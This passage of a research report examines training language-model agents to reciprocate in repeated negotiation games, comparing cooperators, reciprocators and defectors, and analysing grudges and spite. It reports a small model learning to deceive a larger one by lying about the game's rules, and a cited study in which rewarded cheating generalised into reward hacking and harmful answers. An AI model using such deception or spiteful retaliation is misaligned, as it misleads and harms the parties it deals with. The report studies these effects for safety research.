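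The formula multiplies A₂(t) by S(t) on the assumption that the partner is more likely to choose moves that bring it higher returns. If the agent has done well recently, treating the partner well now raises the partner's return on the moves that led to that result, so the partner is more likely to repeat them. If the agent has done badly, treating the partner badly lowers the return on the partner's recent moves and makes it less likely to repeat them.

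Piche and colleagues used a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. With these values, if the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds and 0 before that, S(t) is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and multiplying by βγ gives about 0.77. If both advantages had been −1, the result would be about −0.77. Suppose that cooperating now lowers the agent's return by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, while defecting does the reverse.

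| Move now | Own advantage | Partner's advantage | Update after two good rounds | Update after two bad rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | −1 | +2 | +0.54 | −2.54 |
| Defect | +1 | −2 | −0.54 | +2.54 |

After two good rounds, training makes cooperation more likely even though cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff. After two bad rounds, training strengthens defection more than self-interest alone would, and it can also strengthen a move that hurts both players. For example, if a move lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and its partner's by 2, the update after two bad rounds is −1 + 1.54 = +0.54, which makes the move more likely.

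S(t) measures only how well the agent has done, so it doesn't show who was responsible. It can be positive because the agent exploited its partner, or negative because the agent was unlucky. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents, which adds one such term per partner, all using the same sum. If firm B's padding hurt agent A in a ten-firm component pool, the added terms would push A to treat all nine other firms worse. These terms alone don't distinguish between partners, though the agent might still learn to do so.

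Duque and colleagues tested the method on small networks and got a policy close to tit-for-tat in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. They also proved that the added term is zero when the players are in equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the method has to steer two learners towards cooperation before they settle into constant defection. This may be easier with language models that start out partly cooperative.

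### What changes for a language model

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method's formula scores each turn as a whole, so they gave every token the model produced in a turn the same credit. In Trust-and-Split, the message about the hand therefore gets the same credit as the request for coins.

Piche and colleagues also had to estimate advantages without a second network that predicts returns, because such networks often work poorly with language models. A common alternative is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the average. But in a repeated game, each prompt contains everything that came before, so sampling again at every turn quickly takes too much computation. The team instead ran groups of complete games from the same random seed, the number that determines the game's chance events,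 such as the item values or the hands dealt. An action's advantage is the discounted return from that round onwards minus the average return from the same round in the group's other games. If four games give returns of 30, 40, 50 and 40, the third game's advantage is 50 − 36.7 = 13.3.

Because chance events are the same across the group, this removes much of the luck that would otherwise enter S(t). Some remains because the games in a group may have very different histories by round 7. An agent whose partner turned hostile in round 3 will probably have a low return from round 7 onwards, whatever it does in round 7.

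The third change adds earlier versions of the model as training partners, because a model that plays only its latest version can become good against that version and do badly against older ones. Piche and colleagues saved the earlier versions in a buffer. In each game, the opponent came from the buffer with probability 0.5 and was the current version otherwise. Each saved version is only a small set of adjustments to the same underlying model, so keeping many of them takes little storage.

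β needs care too. If it is too small, training ends in greedy play, as self-interested training does. If it is too large, the added term can outweigh the rest, and agents can raise it by making their own advantages negative, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably avoided greedy play, which was 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. Even so, some training runs still ended in greedy play.

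Training also requires the partner's rewards, which a developer can easily record when both players are its own models. After training, the agent doesn't need these rewards and uses only the information available to any player.

### A mixed pool of partners

Self-interested learning can also lead to cooperation if the training partners vary enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* with small sequence models, networks that choose the next move from the record of play so far. The models were not language models and learned to play only the prisoner's dilemma.

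Each learner played 100-round games for its own payoff. In half of the games its partner was another learner, and in the other half it was a fixed strategy with an opening probability and four response probabilities, all drawn at random. The learners were not told which kind of partner they faced. Under these conditions they came to cooperate with each other, whether they were trained with a standard learning algorithm or a new one that the researchers designed.

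Weis and colleagues explain the result as a sequence of steps and tested the first three separately:

1. They trained a learner only against the random strategies. It learned to work out during a game what kind of partner it had and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this learner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, taking more than its share while keeping cooperation the learner's best reply. A learner that adapts to its partner is vulnerable to this, as in Press and Dyson's simulations.
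3. They paired two agents that had learned extortion. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training made both more cooperative from one game to the next.

In the full method, all of this happens at the same time. The random strategies keep the learners adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by each other, and their attempts to extort each other end in cooperation.

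The researchers then removed parts of the method in two tests, both of which ended in mutual defection. In the first, the learners still met the full range of partners, but they no longer had to work out whom they were facing. They were told at the start of each game whether their partner was another learner or a fixed strategy, and which strategy it was. In the second, they played only against another learner. The second result is less informative because that test also left out preliminary training on games between random strategies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the partners.

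The training target here is a self-interested agent that cooperates when its partner makes this worthwhile. Such an agent should also exploit unconditional cooperators.

Weis and colleagues expect the method to suit large models, which already train on varied data and adapt to what they read, but they did not test this. Piche and colleagues found that without the Advantage Alignment term, their buffer did not prevent greedy play, so a language model would probably need more varied partners than its own past versions.

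## What happens when trained cooperators, reciprocators and defectors meet?

After training, Piche and colleagues matched their agents against one another, so the two targets can be compared directly in language models. In Trust-and-Split, the unconditional cooperators were agents trained on the summed reward, the defectors were agents trained only on their own reward, and the reciprocators were Advantage Alignment agents. The prisoner's dilemma and Split No-Comm involve no messages, so the researchers could write the cooperator and the defector for those games as fixed programs.

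All the trained agents started from the same Qwen model. The researchers trained each kind of agent eight times, with different random seeds, and each pairing played 256 games per run. Agents played only with partners from the same-numbered run, so a reciprocator playing "its own kind" was always playing a copy of itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with the program that always cooperates, and they lost only the first round to the program that always defects. The results in the other two games were less clear.

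### Trust-and-Split

In Trust-and-Split, the players exchange messages about their hidden hands and then ask for shares of ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the better hand and 1 point to the other. If a player asks for p coins and its partner asks for q, the player receives 10p/max(10, p + q) coins. Both players then see the hands and the requests, so each can tell whether the other lied before the next round begins.

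Full cooperation in this game means telling the truth, asking for all ten coins with the better hand and asking for none with the worse one. Two players who do this average 50 points, compared with 27.5 for two who always ask for ten. A player that always asks for ten against a cooperator averages 52.5, only 2.5 more than it would get by cooperating, while the cooperator's average falls by half to 25.

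The table gives the row agent's average points per round, with the standard deviation across the eight runs.

| | Against cooperator | Against reciprocator | Against defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator (summed reward) | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 37.1 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 1.4 |
| Reciprocator (Advantage Alignment) | 44.9 ± 6.3 | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 26.2 ± 1.4 |
| Defector (own reward) | 50.6 ± 0.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 27.5 ± 0 |

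The cooperators did almost perfectly with each other and very badly against defectors. They earned 17.5 against defectors, well below the 25 that full cooperation should earn against a greedy partner. They must have received at most 3.5 coins on average when they held the better hand, although asking for all ten would have brought them five. So they conceded coins even when the coins were worth more to them, perhaps because they had trained only with partners that shared the summed reward. Part of their loss comes from this habit rather than from unconditional cooperation itself.

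Compared with what each cooperator earns when two are paired, a cooperator facing a defector earned 32.4 points less, while the defector earned only 0.7 points more. Even so, a cooperator and a defector together earned 68.1 points, compared with 56.2 for a reciprocator and a defector, so the combined total favours the cooperator unless retaliation changes how the defector behaves.

The reciprocators did much better than the cooperators against defectors, though they still earned slightly less than the defectors did (26.2 to 30.0). They earned only 41.6 with each other, about 8 points less than the cooperators earned with each other. Much of this gap comes from two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.3.

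Against cooperators, the reciprocators earned 44.9 points and the cooperators 37.1, so on average the reciprocators partly exploited a partner that would never have retaliated. The same two runs may account for this gap. If those two greedy agents treated cooperators as the trained defectors did, the other six reciprocators would have averaged about 43 points and their cooperator partners about 44. The Trust-and-Split averages therefore can't show whether a successfully trained reciprocator exploits cooperators.

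### Split No-Comm

In Split No-Comm, both players know what the hats, books and balls are worth to each of them. There are ten of each, and the game draws values of 1 or 10 for each player so that they value at least one kind differently but the full set is worth the same to both. In every round, therefore, one kind is worth more to the first player, another is worth more to the second, and the third is worth the same to both.

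The fixed cooperator asks for all of the kind it values more, none of the kind its partner values more, and half of the third kind. The fixed defector asks for ten of every kind. Two cooperators each get 100 points from the kind they value more and, on average, 27.5 from half of the third, for a total of 127.5. That total follows from the rules, while the other figures are from Piche and colleagues' matches.

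| | Against cooperator | Against reciprocator | Against defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator (fixed program) | 127.5 | 102.7 ± 19.4 | 68.3 |
| Reciprocator (Advantage Alignment) | 134 ± 5.3 | 109.8 ± 17.5 | 82.0 ± 0.3 |
| Defector (fixed program) | 141.7 | 86.5 ± 1.9 | 82.5 |

The reciprocators lost very little to defectors here, about as much as they would lose by cooperating for one round at the start of a match. When paired with copies of themselves, they reached 86% of the highest possible payoff. Two of the eight runs again ended in constant greed.

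Those two runs do not explain the exploitation of cooperators in this game. Even if the agents from those runs took everything a defector can take from the fixed cooperator, the other six agents must still have averaged about 131 points to the cooperator's 114. Their average would have been 127.5 if they had cooperated fully. Advantage Alignment does not always lead to this exploitation. Duque and colleagues tested small networks in a game where players collect coins of two colours and lose points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Their agents cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and a partner that always defected could not exploit them.

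Without defectors, the choice between the two targets in Split No-Comm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. An agent earns more as a reciprocator than as a cooperator, whether its partner is a cooperator (134 instead of 127.5) or a reciprocator (109.8 instead of 102.7), yet two reciprocators earn less than two cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, an agent earns more by being the same type as its partner. A developer who wants the best average score for its own agent may therefore choose different targets in the two games, even with the same partners.

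### How many defectors make reciprocity worthwhile?

Piche and colleagues did not calculate how common defectors must be before the reciprocator earns more than the cooperator. The break-even points here are this report's own arithmetic from their averages. Suppose that a share d of an agent's partners in Trust-and-Split are defectors and all the others are summed-reward cooperators. The cooperator then expects 49.9(1 − d) + 17.5d points a round, and the reciprocator 44.9(1 − d) + 26.2d. The cooperator earns more as long as

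d < 5.0/(5.0 + 8.7), or about 36%.

If each kind of agent instead meets only defectors and its own kind, the gap without defectors is 8.3 points and the break-even point rises to about 49%. The next table gives the same comparison for Split No-Comm and adds the case where all the other partners are reciprocators.

| Partners who are not defectors | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
| --- | --- | --- |
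| All cooperators | Cooperator ahead below 36% defectors | Reciprocator always ahead |
| The agent's own kind | Cooperator ahead below 49% | Cooperator ahead below 56% |
| All reciprocators | Reciprocator always ahead | Reciprocator always ahead |

These percentages are much less certain than they look. The 36% depends on a gap of 5.0 points, but the reciprocators' average against cooperators comes from only eight runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Moving that average by two standard errors in either direction puts the break-even point anywhere from about 6% to 52%. The percentages also depend on which agents are used. Without the two greedy runs, the 49% falls to about 30%. A cooperator that asked for all the coins whenever it held the better hand would earn 25 against defectors instead of 17.5, and the 36% would rise to about 81%.

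The calculation also treats the defectors as fixed, whereas partners that can learn may come to exploit agents that never retaliate.

### Training an agent to exploit a fixed one

Piche and colleagues tested this possibility by freezing one agent and training another to earn as much as possible against it. The first frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, run at its low reasoning setting. The learner was again the small Qwen model, and the game was Trust-and-Split.

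The learner did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and its advantage kept growing. One method was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and, in the published example, worked through the arithmetic without considering that its partner might be deceiving it. The learner's advantage is an average over three runs. In a single run against GPT-5 Nano, the learner also gained an advantage after about 150 steps.

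When the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents instead, new learners, on average over eight runs, failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence than the matches against defectors, because the learner could look for a weakness in the particular agent it faced. The result also bears on whether retaliation changes a partner's behaviour, because the same self-interested training that produced defectors when two learners trained together produced cooperation when a learner trained against a fixed reciprocator.

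The difference in how exploitable the two targets were may not be due to reciprocity alone, because the Advantage Alignment agents had trained on Trust-and-Split for hundreds of steps and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Experience with the game might be enough to stop an agent from believing that scissors beats rock. A frozen summed-reward cooperator would have been a better comparison, since it would have had the same experience without learning to retaliate. A stronger learner or a different training method might also find a way to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents.

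*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with small networks and a different method. The agent sees only its own reward. It predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move and estimates how the partner fares by swapping the two players' places in its own estimates of value. Adding this estimate to its own value gives the agent a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one. The agent switches between the two according to how cooperative its partner has been.

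Morri and colleagues then froze the trained agent and paired it with ordinary learners, which learned to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting. The same happened when both sides were still learning, so the reciprocator did not have to be fully trained first. This makes it more likely that the result in Trust-and-Split came from reciprocity rather than some peculiarity of Advantage Alignment. However, the method assumes that both players have the same available moves and face the same kind of game. Swapping places would give a poor estimate of the interests of a partner that wanted something quite different.

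### How dependable is the training?

Piche and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, training three new agents for each version. The table shows the average payoffs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.4 ± 17.0 | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 0.5 |
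| No comparison within groups of games | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.3 ± 17.3 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 ± 0 | 83.5 ± 2.8 | 29.0 ± 0.9 |

The Advantage Alignment term produces the cooperation, since agents became greedy in every run without it. Each of the other two parts was essential in only one game. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained without earlier versions of themselves did as well as those trained with the full method, and their results varied much less. But these payoffs measure only how well agents cooperate in training, not whether an agent trained without its earlier versions would still withstand a defector.

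Piche and colleagues also tried prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, explaining what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model played much like tit-for-tat, so the results in that game give little reason to train an agent. In the other two games, the prompted model did not cooperate robustly. The case for training therefore depends on the games in which an agent has to judge for itself whether a request or message was fair. A more capable model might manage this from a prompt.

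The method is less reliable than its averages against defectors suggest, because the greedy agents that some runs produced also do well in those matches. With two failures in eight runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 65%. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own outputs during play drifted away from those used in training, and the model increasingly failed to follow the required answer format. A developer can spot such a run by its low reward and start again, which for Trust-and-Split takes about 48 hours on one H100 chip. The failures therefore increase the compute needed to train a reciprocator but do not rule it out as a target.

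It is less clear whether the method works on other models. The researchers tried it on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from another family, with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and all three runs failed. After about 400 steps, the outputs became much more random and then malformed. Different settings might fix this, but so far the evidence that Advantage Alignment can make a language model reciprocal comes only from Qwen 2.5. The researchers also warn that behaviour can depend on the answer format specified in the prompt.

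Pairing agents only within the same run also leaves untested how separately trained agents would do together. If two firms each trained a reciprocator, the two agents might have learned different ideas of what counts as fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes this problem in small agents trained with LOLA. Separately trained agents cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. But in an asymmetric game with several efficient outcomes, different runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to cooperate. In another game, an agent based on Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching rule punished some of its partner's moves as defections, even though the partner was pursuing an impartial measure of both players' welfare. The reciprocators' 41.6 in Trust-and-Split may therefore overstate how well independently trained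 reciprocators would do together, and the cooperators' 49.9 may do the same for cooperators.

All of Piche and colleagues' games have two players, so an agent that suffers a defection knows who defected, and its retaliation hits only that player. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players for this reason. Duque and colleagues report high scores from applying Advantage Alignment to small networks in Commons Harvest, a larger game in which players gather from a shared resource and can exhaust it by taking too much. No comparable test exists for language models, so these match results don't show how the honest firms' agents in a ten-firm component pool would respond to retaliation that also hurt them.

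## Does training in reciprocity teach retaliation and grudges?

A developer who trains an agent to reciprocate is training it to retaliate, since an unconditional cooperator differs only in that it never retaliates. The agent might also learn to keep retaliating after its partner resumes cooperating, or to value the partner's loss for its own sake.

### Four agents that place the same order

Suppose B padded its February order, and in March A orders 900 units when its firm needs 600. Any of these agents would place that order:

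- An agent that practises **bounded retaliation** pads in March and returns to honest figures soon after B does.
- An agent with a **grudge** is still padding in December, although B has been honest since March.
- An agent that punishes for **deterrence** pads because this makes B less likely to do it again. If B were about to leave the pool, the agent would have no reason to punish it.
- A **spiteful** agent values the shortage at B's firm in itself. It would accept a cost to cause one even if B were leaving.

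Grudges differ from bounded retaliation in how long the punishment lasts, and either can be motivated by deterrence or spite. An agent playing grim trigger holds a grudge, but the prospect of endless punishment may serve purely to deter. A spiteful agent might still stop punishing after a month.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of whether an agent retaliates to deter or out of spite, because defecting also raises the agent's own payoff in that round, so greed would produce the same move. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a game in which punishing lowers the agent's own payoff. Two players start with 100 points each. The model has given away 50, which were doubled before reaching its partner, and the partner has given nothing, so they now hold 50 and 200. The model can spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner, and no further round follows. An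 agent that punishes only to deter this partner would therefore keep its 6 points. If the model spends them, it may be vengeful, or it may be copying what people do in that position.

### How training could select for spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, count vengefulness as a form of spite because a vengeful agent values harm to those it believes have done wrong. They don't count punishment as spite if it serves some further purpose. They focus on preferences because they expect an agent to protect them, which would make spite harder to remove later than an ordinary habit.

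They also argue that spite makes conflict more likely, because the other side's losses offset the agent's own. The repeated prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this. Suppose A counts every point B earns as a loss of w points to itself. Each round of mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3w to A and each round of mutual defection 1 − w, while exploiting B is still worth 5. If B plays grim trigger, A does better by cooperating only if the continuation probability δ is at least (2 + 3w)/(4 + w). This threshold is 1/2 for an agent without spite and 0.78 when w is 1/2. When w is 1, no continuation probability below 1 is high enough.

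Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which training might select for a spiteful preference. In one, spite makes threats believable. If B knows that A values harming cheats, B will expect punishment even when punishing leaves A worse off, and will give way. This works only if B can tell what A values. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour preferences about other players' payoffs when nobody can observe those preferences.

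Training can also reward spite directly. If it keeps whichever agent scores best in its group, lowering the others' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own. An agent that spends 6 points to reduce a rival's score by 30 ends up with fewer points but gains 24 relative to that rival. Macé and colleagues therefore recommend selecting on absolute performance, which self-interested and summed-reward training already do.

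Advantage Alignment is a less clear case. After a run of bad rounds, it can reward an agent for hurting its partner to influence the partner's behavior, even when the move also hurts the agent. A model could instead learn the cruder habit of harming any partner when things go badly.

A third route is imitation. A model trained on demonstrations from people who retaliate when it does them no good may learn to treat harm as the goal. Macé and colleagues cite a review of research on revenge which found that people punish partners they know they will never meet again, and that they set the punishment more to match the offence than to prevent another. Filtering such examples out of the demonstrations would help, but the model's earlier training will already have included a great deal of text about revenge.

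Finally, training in reciprocity could teach a useful lesson that generalises badly. People probably evolved a taste for revenge because it deters harm, yet some have imagined eternal torment for sinners, which deters nobody once it has begun. "Harm those who defect" is also a simpler rule than working out each time whether punishment will do any good, and Macé and colleagues suggest that training may favour the simpler rule.

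### A threat that training never carries out

Their example of a training process that fails to correct excessive harshness uses grim trigger. It can be set out in steps:

1. Early in training, agents sometimes defect. Those whose partners punish them do worse and learn to cooperate.
2. Suppose the punishment that brings this about is grim trigger's. Both agents now cooperate in every round, because defecting once would cost them all later cooperation.
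3. The punishment no longer happens. Two grim-trigger agents earn 3 points a round, exactly what two tit-for-tat agents earn, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the milder rule.
4. After training, a partner defects by mistake, or the agent meets a stranger with different habits. The agent then carries out a punishment that training had no occasion to correct.

The argument holds whether the agent punishes to deter others or out of spite, because reward does not change how harshly it punishes.

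How well the argument applies depends on how often defections still occur late in training. A language model chooses its moves partly at random, so it sometimes defects by accident. If each player slips in this way in 1% of rounds, about 18% of ten-round games contain at least one slip. If one of two grim-trigger agents slips in round 2, each loses 16 points over the rest of the game, which is a strong training signal against the rule. The signal weakens as training makes the model's moves less random. At one slip in 10,000 moves, only about 0.2% of games contain one, and the expected loss is roughly 0.03 points a game, so any harshness that remains by then may well persist.

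### Whether varied partners correct it

Piche and colleagues train an agent with a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, and Weis and colleagues train agents with partners that play random strategies. Some of these partners defect, so the agents have to carry out their punishments. This partly answers the argument, but whether it teaches forgiveness depends on what the partner does after defecting.

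Suppose the partner defects in round 2 and the agent retaliates in round 3. The table shows what the agent earns per round from round 4 onwards.

| Partner's later behaviour | Agent keeps defecting | Agent returns to cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always defects | 1 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Copies the agent's last move | 1 | 3, after one round at 0 |

Only the partner that copies the agent gives a self-interested learner a reason to stop retaliating. Permanent retaliation is the best response to a constant defector, and it also earns the agent more than cooperation would against a partner that has gone back to cooperating unconditionally. Training with only these two partners would teach the agent to hold grudges, or at least to behave as if it did. Many of the random strategies used by Weis and colleagues respond to the agent's moves, so their learners should forgive partners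 that would otherwise retaliate and keep exploiting those that would not.

A buffer of an agent's earlier versions contains only behaviour from the same training run. If those versions were mostly greedy, the agent gets little practice with partners that stop cooperating and then resume. Piche and colleagues also trained agents without the buffer but did not measure how long those agents punished, so the comparison can't show whether the buffer made agents punish less.

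A developer can supply the missing experience by overriding the partner's move in a few random rounds and then letting the partner cooperate again. If the developer also added Tennant and colleagues' penalty for betraying a cooperator, the agent would lose 3 points for every extra round it held a grudge. Macé and colleagues propose a similar but broader approach of searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful behaviour in them.

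### What trained reciprocators did after a defection

Piche and colleagues published three transcripts in which a partner defects against an Advantage Alignment agent and later cooperates again. In Trust-and-Split, the partner asked greedily for coins while holding the worse hand. The agent defected in round 7 and was cooperating again in round 9, after its partner had resumed cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent defected in round 3 and cooperated in rounds 4 and 5. In Split No-Comm, the partner defected in round 2, and the agent defected in rounds 3 and 4 before returning to fair requests.

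None of these agents was playing grim trigger in those games. But the researchers chose the transcripts as illustrations and do not report how often agents recovered or how long it took. Their other results don't settle the question either. New learners trained against the frozen agents came to cooperate, but a frozen grim-trigger agent could also have taught them to cooperate by punishing their first defection for the rest of the game. In the two runs out of eight that ended in greedy play, agents defected constantly regardless of their partner's past conduct, which an observer could easily mistake for a grudge.

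The sum of the agent's recent advantages in the training formula roughly indicates how long retaliation should last. Suppose one bad round contributes −1 and later rounds contribute 0. With the discount of 0.9 that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, the sum takes about seven rounds to shrink by half. With the 0.96 they used for Trust-and-Split, it takes 17, which is longer than the whole game. But if the round immediately after the bad one contributes +1, the sum becomes slightly positive (0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09), and the formula then favours treating the partner well. The formula therefore supports short retaliation when the partner's return to cooperation quickly improves the agent's results, and longer retaliation when those results stay poor, whether or not the partner is responsible.

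### Evidence from models without this training

Other experiments have tested forgiveness in models without specific training in reciprocity. They show how forgiving a model may be before a developer begins that training, and how easy it is to misread a defection as a grudge.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, collected 8,640 game records from four models. In each game, two copies of a model learned the outcome of a previous round, which the researchers had assigned. Each copy decided whether to apologise. In one of the two experiments, a copy that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation. The copies then saw each other's messages and chose their next moves at the same time. The table covers cases from the compensation experiment in which one copy had exploited the other.

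| Model | Exploited copy defected next | Both cooperated after a compensated apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59 of 60 | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 60 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 60 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 | 29 of 29 |

Compensation was most clearly associated with forgiveness in Gemini. The exploited copy cooperated in all 8 cases where the offender offered compensation, but in only 4 of the 22 where the offender just apologised, even though the offender then cooperated in all 22. The models chose when to compensate, so these figures can't show that compensation caused the forgiveness. GPT-5.5 almost always forgave, so compensation could have made little difference, and Claude's copies reached mutual cooperation less often with compensation than without it.

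Mistral looks the most unforgiving. In one set of 30 cases, the exploited copy apologised and then defected every time, while the copy that had exploited it cooperated in 21. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe this as continuing to defect even when the opponent cooperated. But the exploited copy had cooperated in the assigned round, and it had to choose its next move without seeing the opponent's. Tit-for-tat would also have defected. The experiment recorded only one move after the assigned outcome, so we can't tell a single retaliation from the start of a grudge. Mistral may not have meant to retaliate, because in all 30 cases its message proposed that both players choose the defecting option as a way to rebuild trust.

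*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) followed an agent for longer. Two players, run on Google's Gemini Pro, chose how much to produce, and each extra unit lowered the price for both. They had settled on 3.75 units each, which maximises their joint profit. In round 6, the researchers forced one player to produce 5.625, and the other responded with 5. When the first player cut its output to 2.5 in round 7, the other returned to 3.75. At the end of a game with no forced increase, a player chose the output that was best for itself. A spiteful player would have produced more, giving up some profit to lower the price further.

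This is close to a good recovery test, and the result fits deterrence better than spite. However, Yao and colleagues show only one such run, and in it the offender did more than return to cooperation. The cooperative prompt they print, which is for a different game, also tells the agent to punish exploitation in the next round. An agent's behavior when following such an instruction is little evidence of its own tendencies.

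Grudge-like play can also develop without any sign of growing hostility. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Cooperation fell as the visible record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. The content of the record mattered more than its length. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, the researchers replaced all but the last two with invented rounds of cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

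Defections therefore kept affecting play long after they happened, as they would in an agent with a grudge. But when Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' written reasoning, they found that defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common as before, while cooperative words such as "trust" had become rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. The models seem to have stopped planning for cooperation, which is different from wanting to harm, although word counts are only weak evidence of motive.

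*neuralFOMO* (2025) is the only source here that calls its example spite. After an aggressive move by its opponent, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. Giving up points to harm an opponent is the right kind of evidence for spite, but this is a single transcript. The same choice could also be a way to finish ahead or, if more rounds were to follow, to discourage another aggressive move.

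### Whether retaliation spreads to other tasks

A brief search found no study that trained a language model to reciprocate and then tested it for hostility in unrelated tasks, such as answering a rude customer or reviewing a competitor's work. For now, the evidence on how such training affects behavior in other tasks is indirect.

Liu and colleagues showed that training a model to cooperate in one game can make it cooperate more in others. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a game about contributing to a common fund, then tested it on three other games. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the trained model played only with copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it learned to forgive or stopped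 retaliating altogether. Retaliatory reasoning might carry over between games as easily, but nobody seems to have tested this.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) offers an analogy from research on rewarded misbehaviour. The study trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On new tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one benchmark but only slightly on another. The rate also rose only slightly on text-based tasks with a flawed grading rule. A second experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests only when the request was written as a maths problem. The rate of harmful answers to new requests in that form rose from 8% to 82%. It rose somewhat for requests written as code and barely for plainly worded requests.

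A behaviour learned under one condition can thus stay largely confined to that condition. For a reciprocal agent, that would be a recent defection by somebody else. But Khursheed and colleagues also penalised harmful answers to plain requests during training, which must partly explain why the behaviour stayed narrow. Training only in games would provide no such contrast. The comparison is also loose because cheating and harmful answers broke rules the models were supposed to follow, whereas the developer of a reciprocal agent wants measured retaliation.

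### If the agent could not punish

One objection to removing spite is that an agent known to be unwilling to punish is easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues partly accept this. They want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they acknowledge that rivals may offer worse deals to an agent that seems less spiteful.

Macé and colleagues reply that the effect is probably small, because other agents will not react much to a change in how spiteful an agent is. Rivals may not know what determines the agent's preferences, or may already have committed to a course of action. They add that reducing spite matters most when a developer has otherwise failed to give an AI system the intended goals, and that nobody need regret such a system getting worse deals. They consider the work only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

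The last part of the reply doesn't help a developer whose agent works as intended. The first part is also weaker in repeated dealings, where a partner can defect once and watch what happens. But the partner then learns only whether the agent retaliates, and an agent without spite can still retaliate. In the component pool, if A retaliated only to deter, it would pad its March order just as a vengeful A would, so B would gain nothing from learning which kind of agent A is.

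The objection still applies when punishing leaves the agent worse off and no later dealings can make up the loss. An agent that punishes only to deter, and decides case by case, would let the offence pass, and a partner that foresaw this would cheat in the last month of the relationship. An agent could avoid this by following a fixed policy of punishing, because the policy deters even if the single act leaves the agent worse off. Macé and colleagues think that training an agent to punish on these grounds may be desirable in principle but difficult in practice. A developer who can't do it has to choose between accepting some exploitation at the end of a relationship and giving the agent a motive to retaliate that may persist after the game ends.

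### Counting rounds to recovery

A developer can measure grudges by pairing the agent with a scripted partner that defects only once and counting the agent's defections after that. The table gives the expected count for several rules and for four models, with the models' counts calculated from their answers in Pal and colleagues' study.

| Rule or model | Defections after one lapse |
| --- | --- |
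| Always-cooperate, tit-for-two-tats | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (1/3) | 0.67 on average |
| Tit-for-tat, Forgiver, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | About 1.9 on average |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule with α = 1.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 50 on average |
| Grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, GPT-4o | No recovery |

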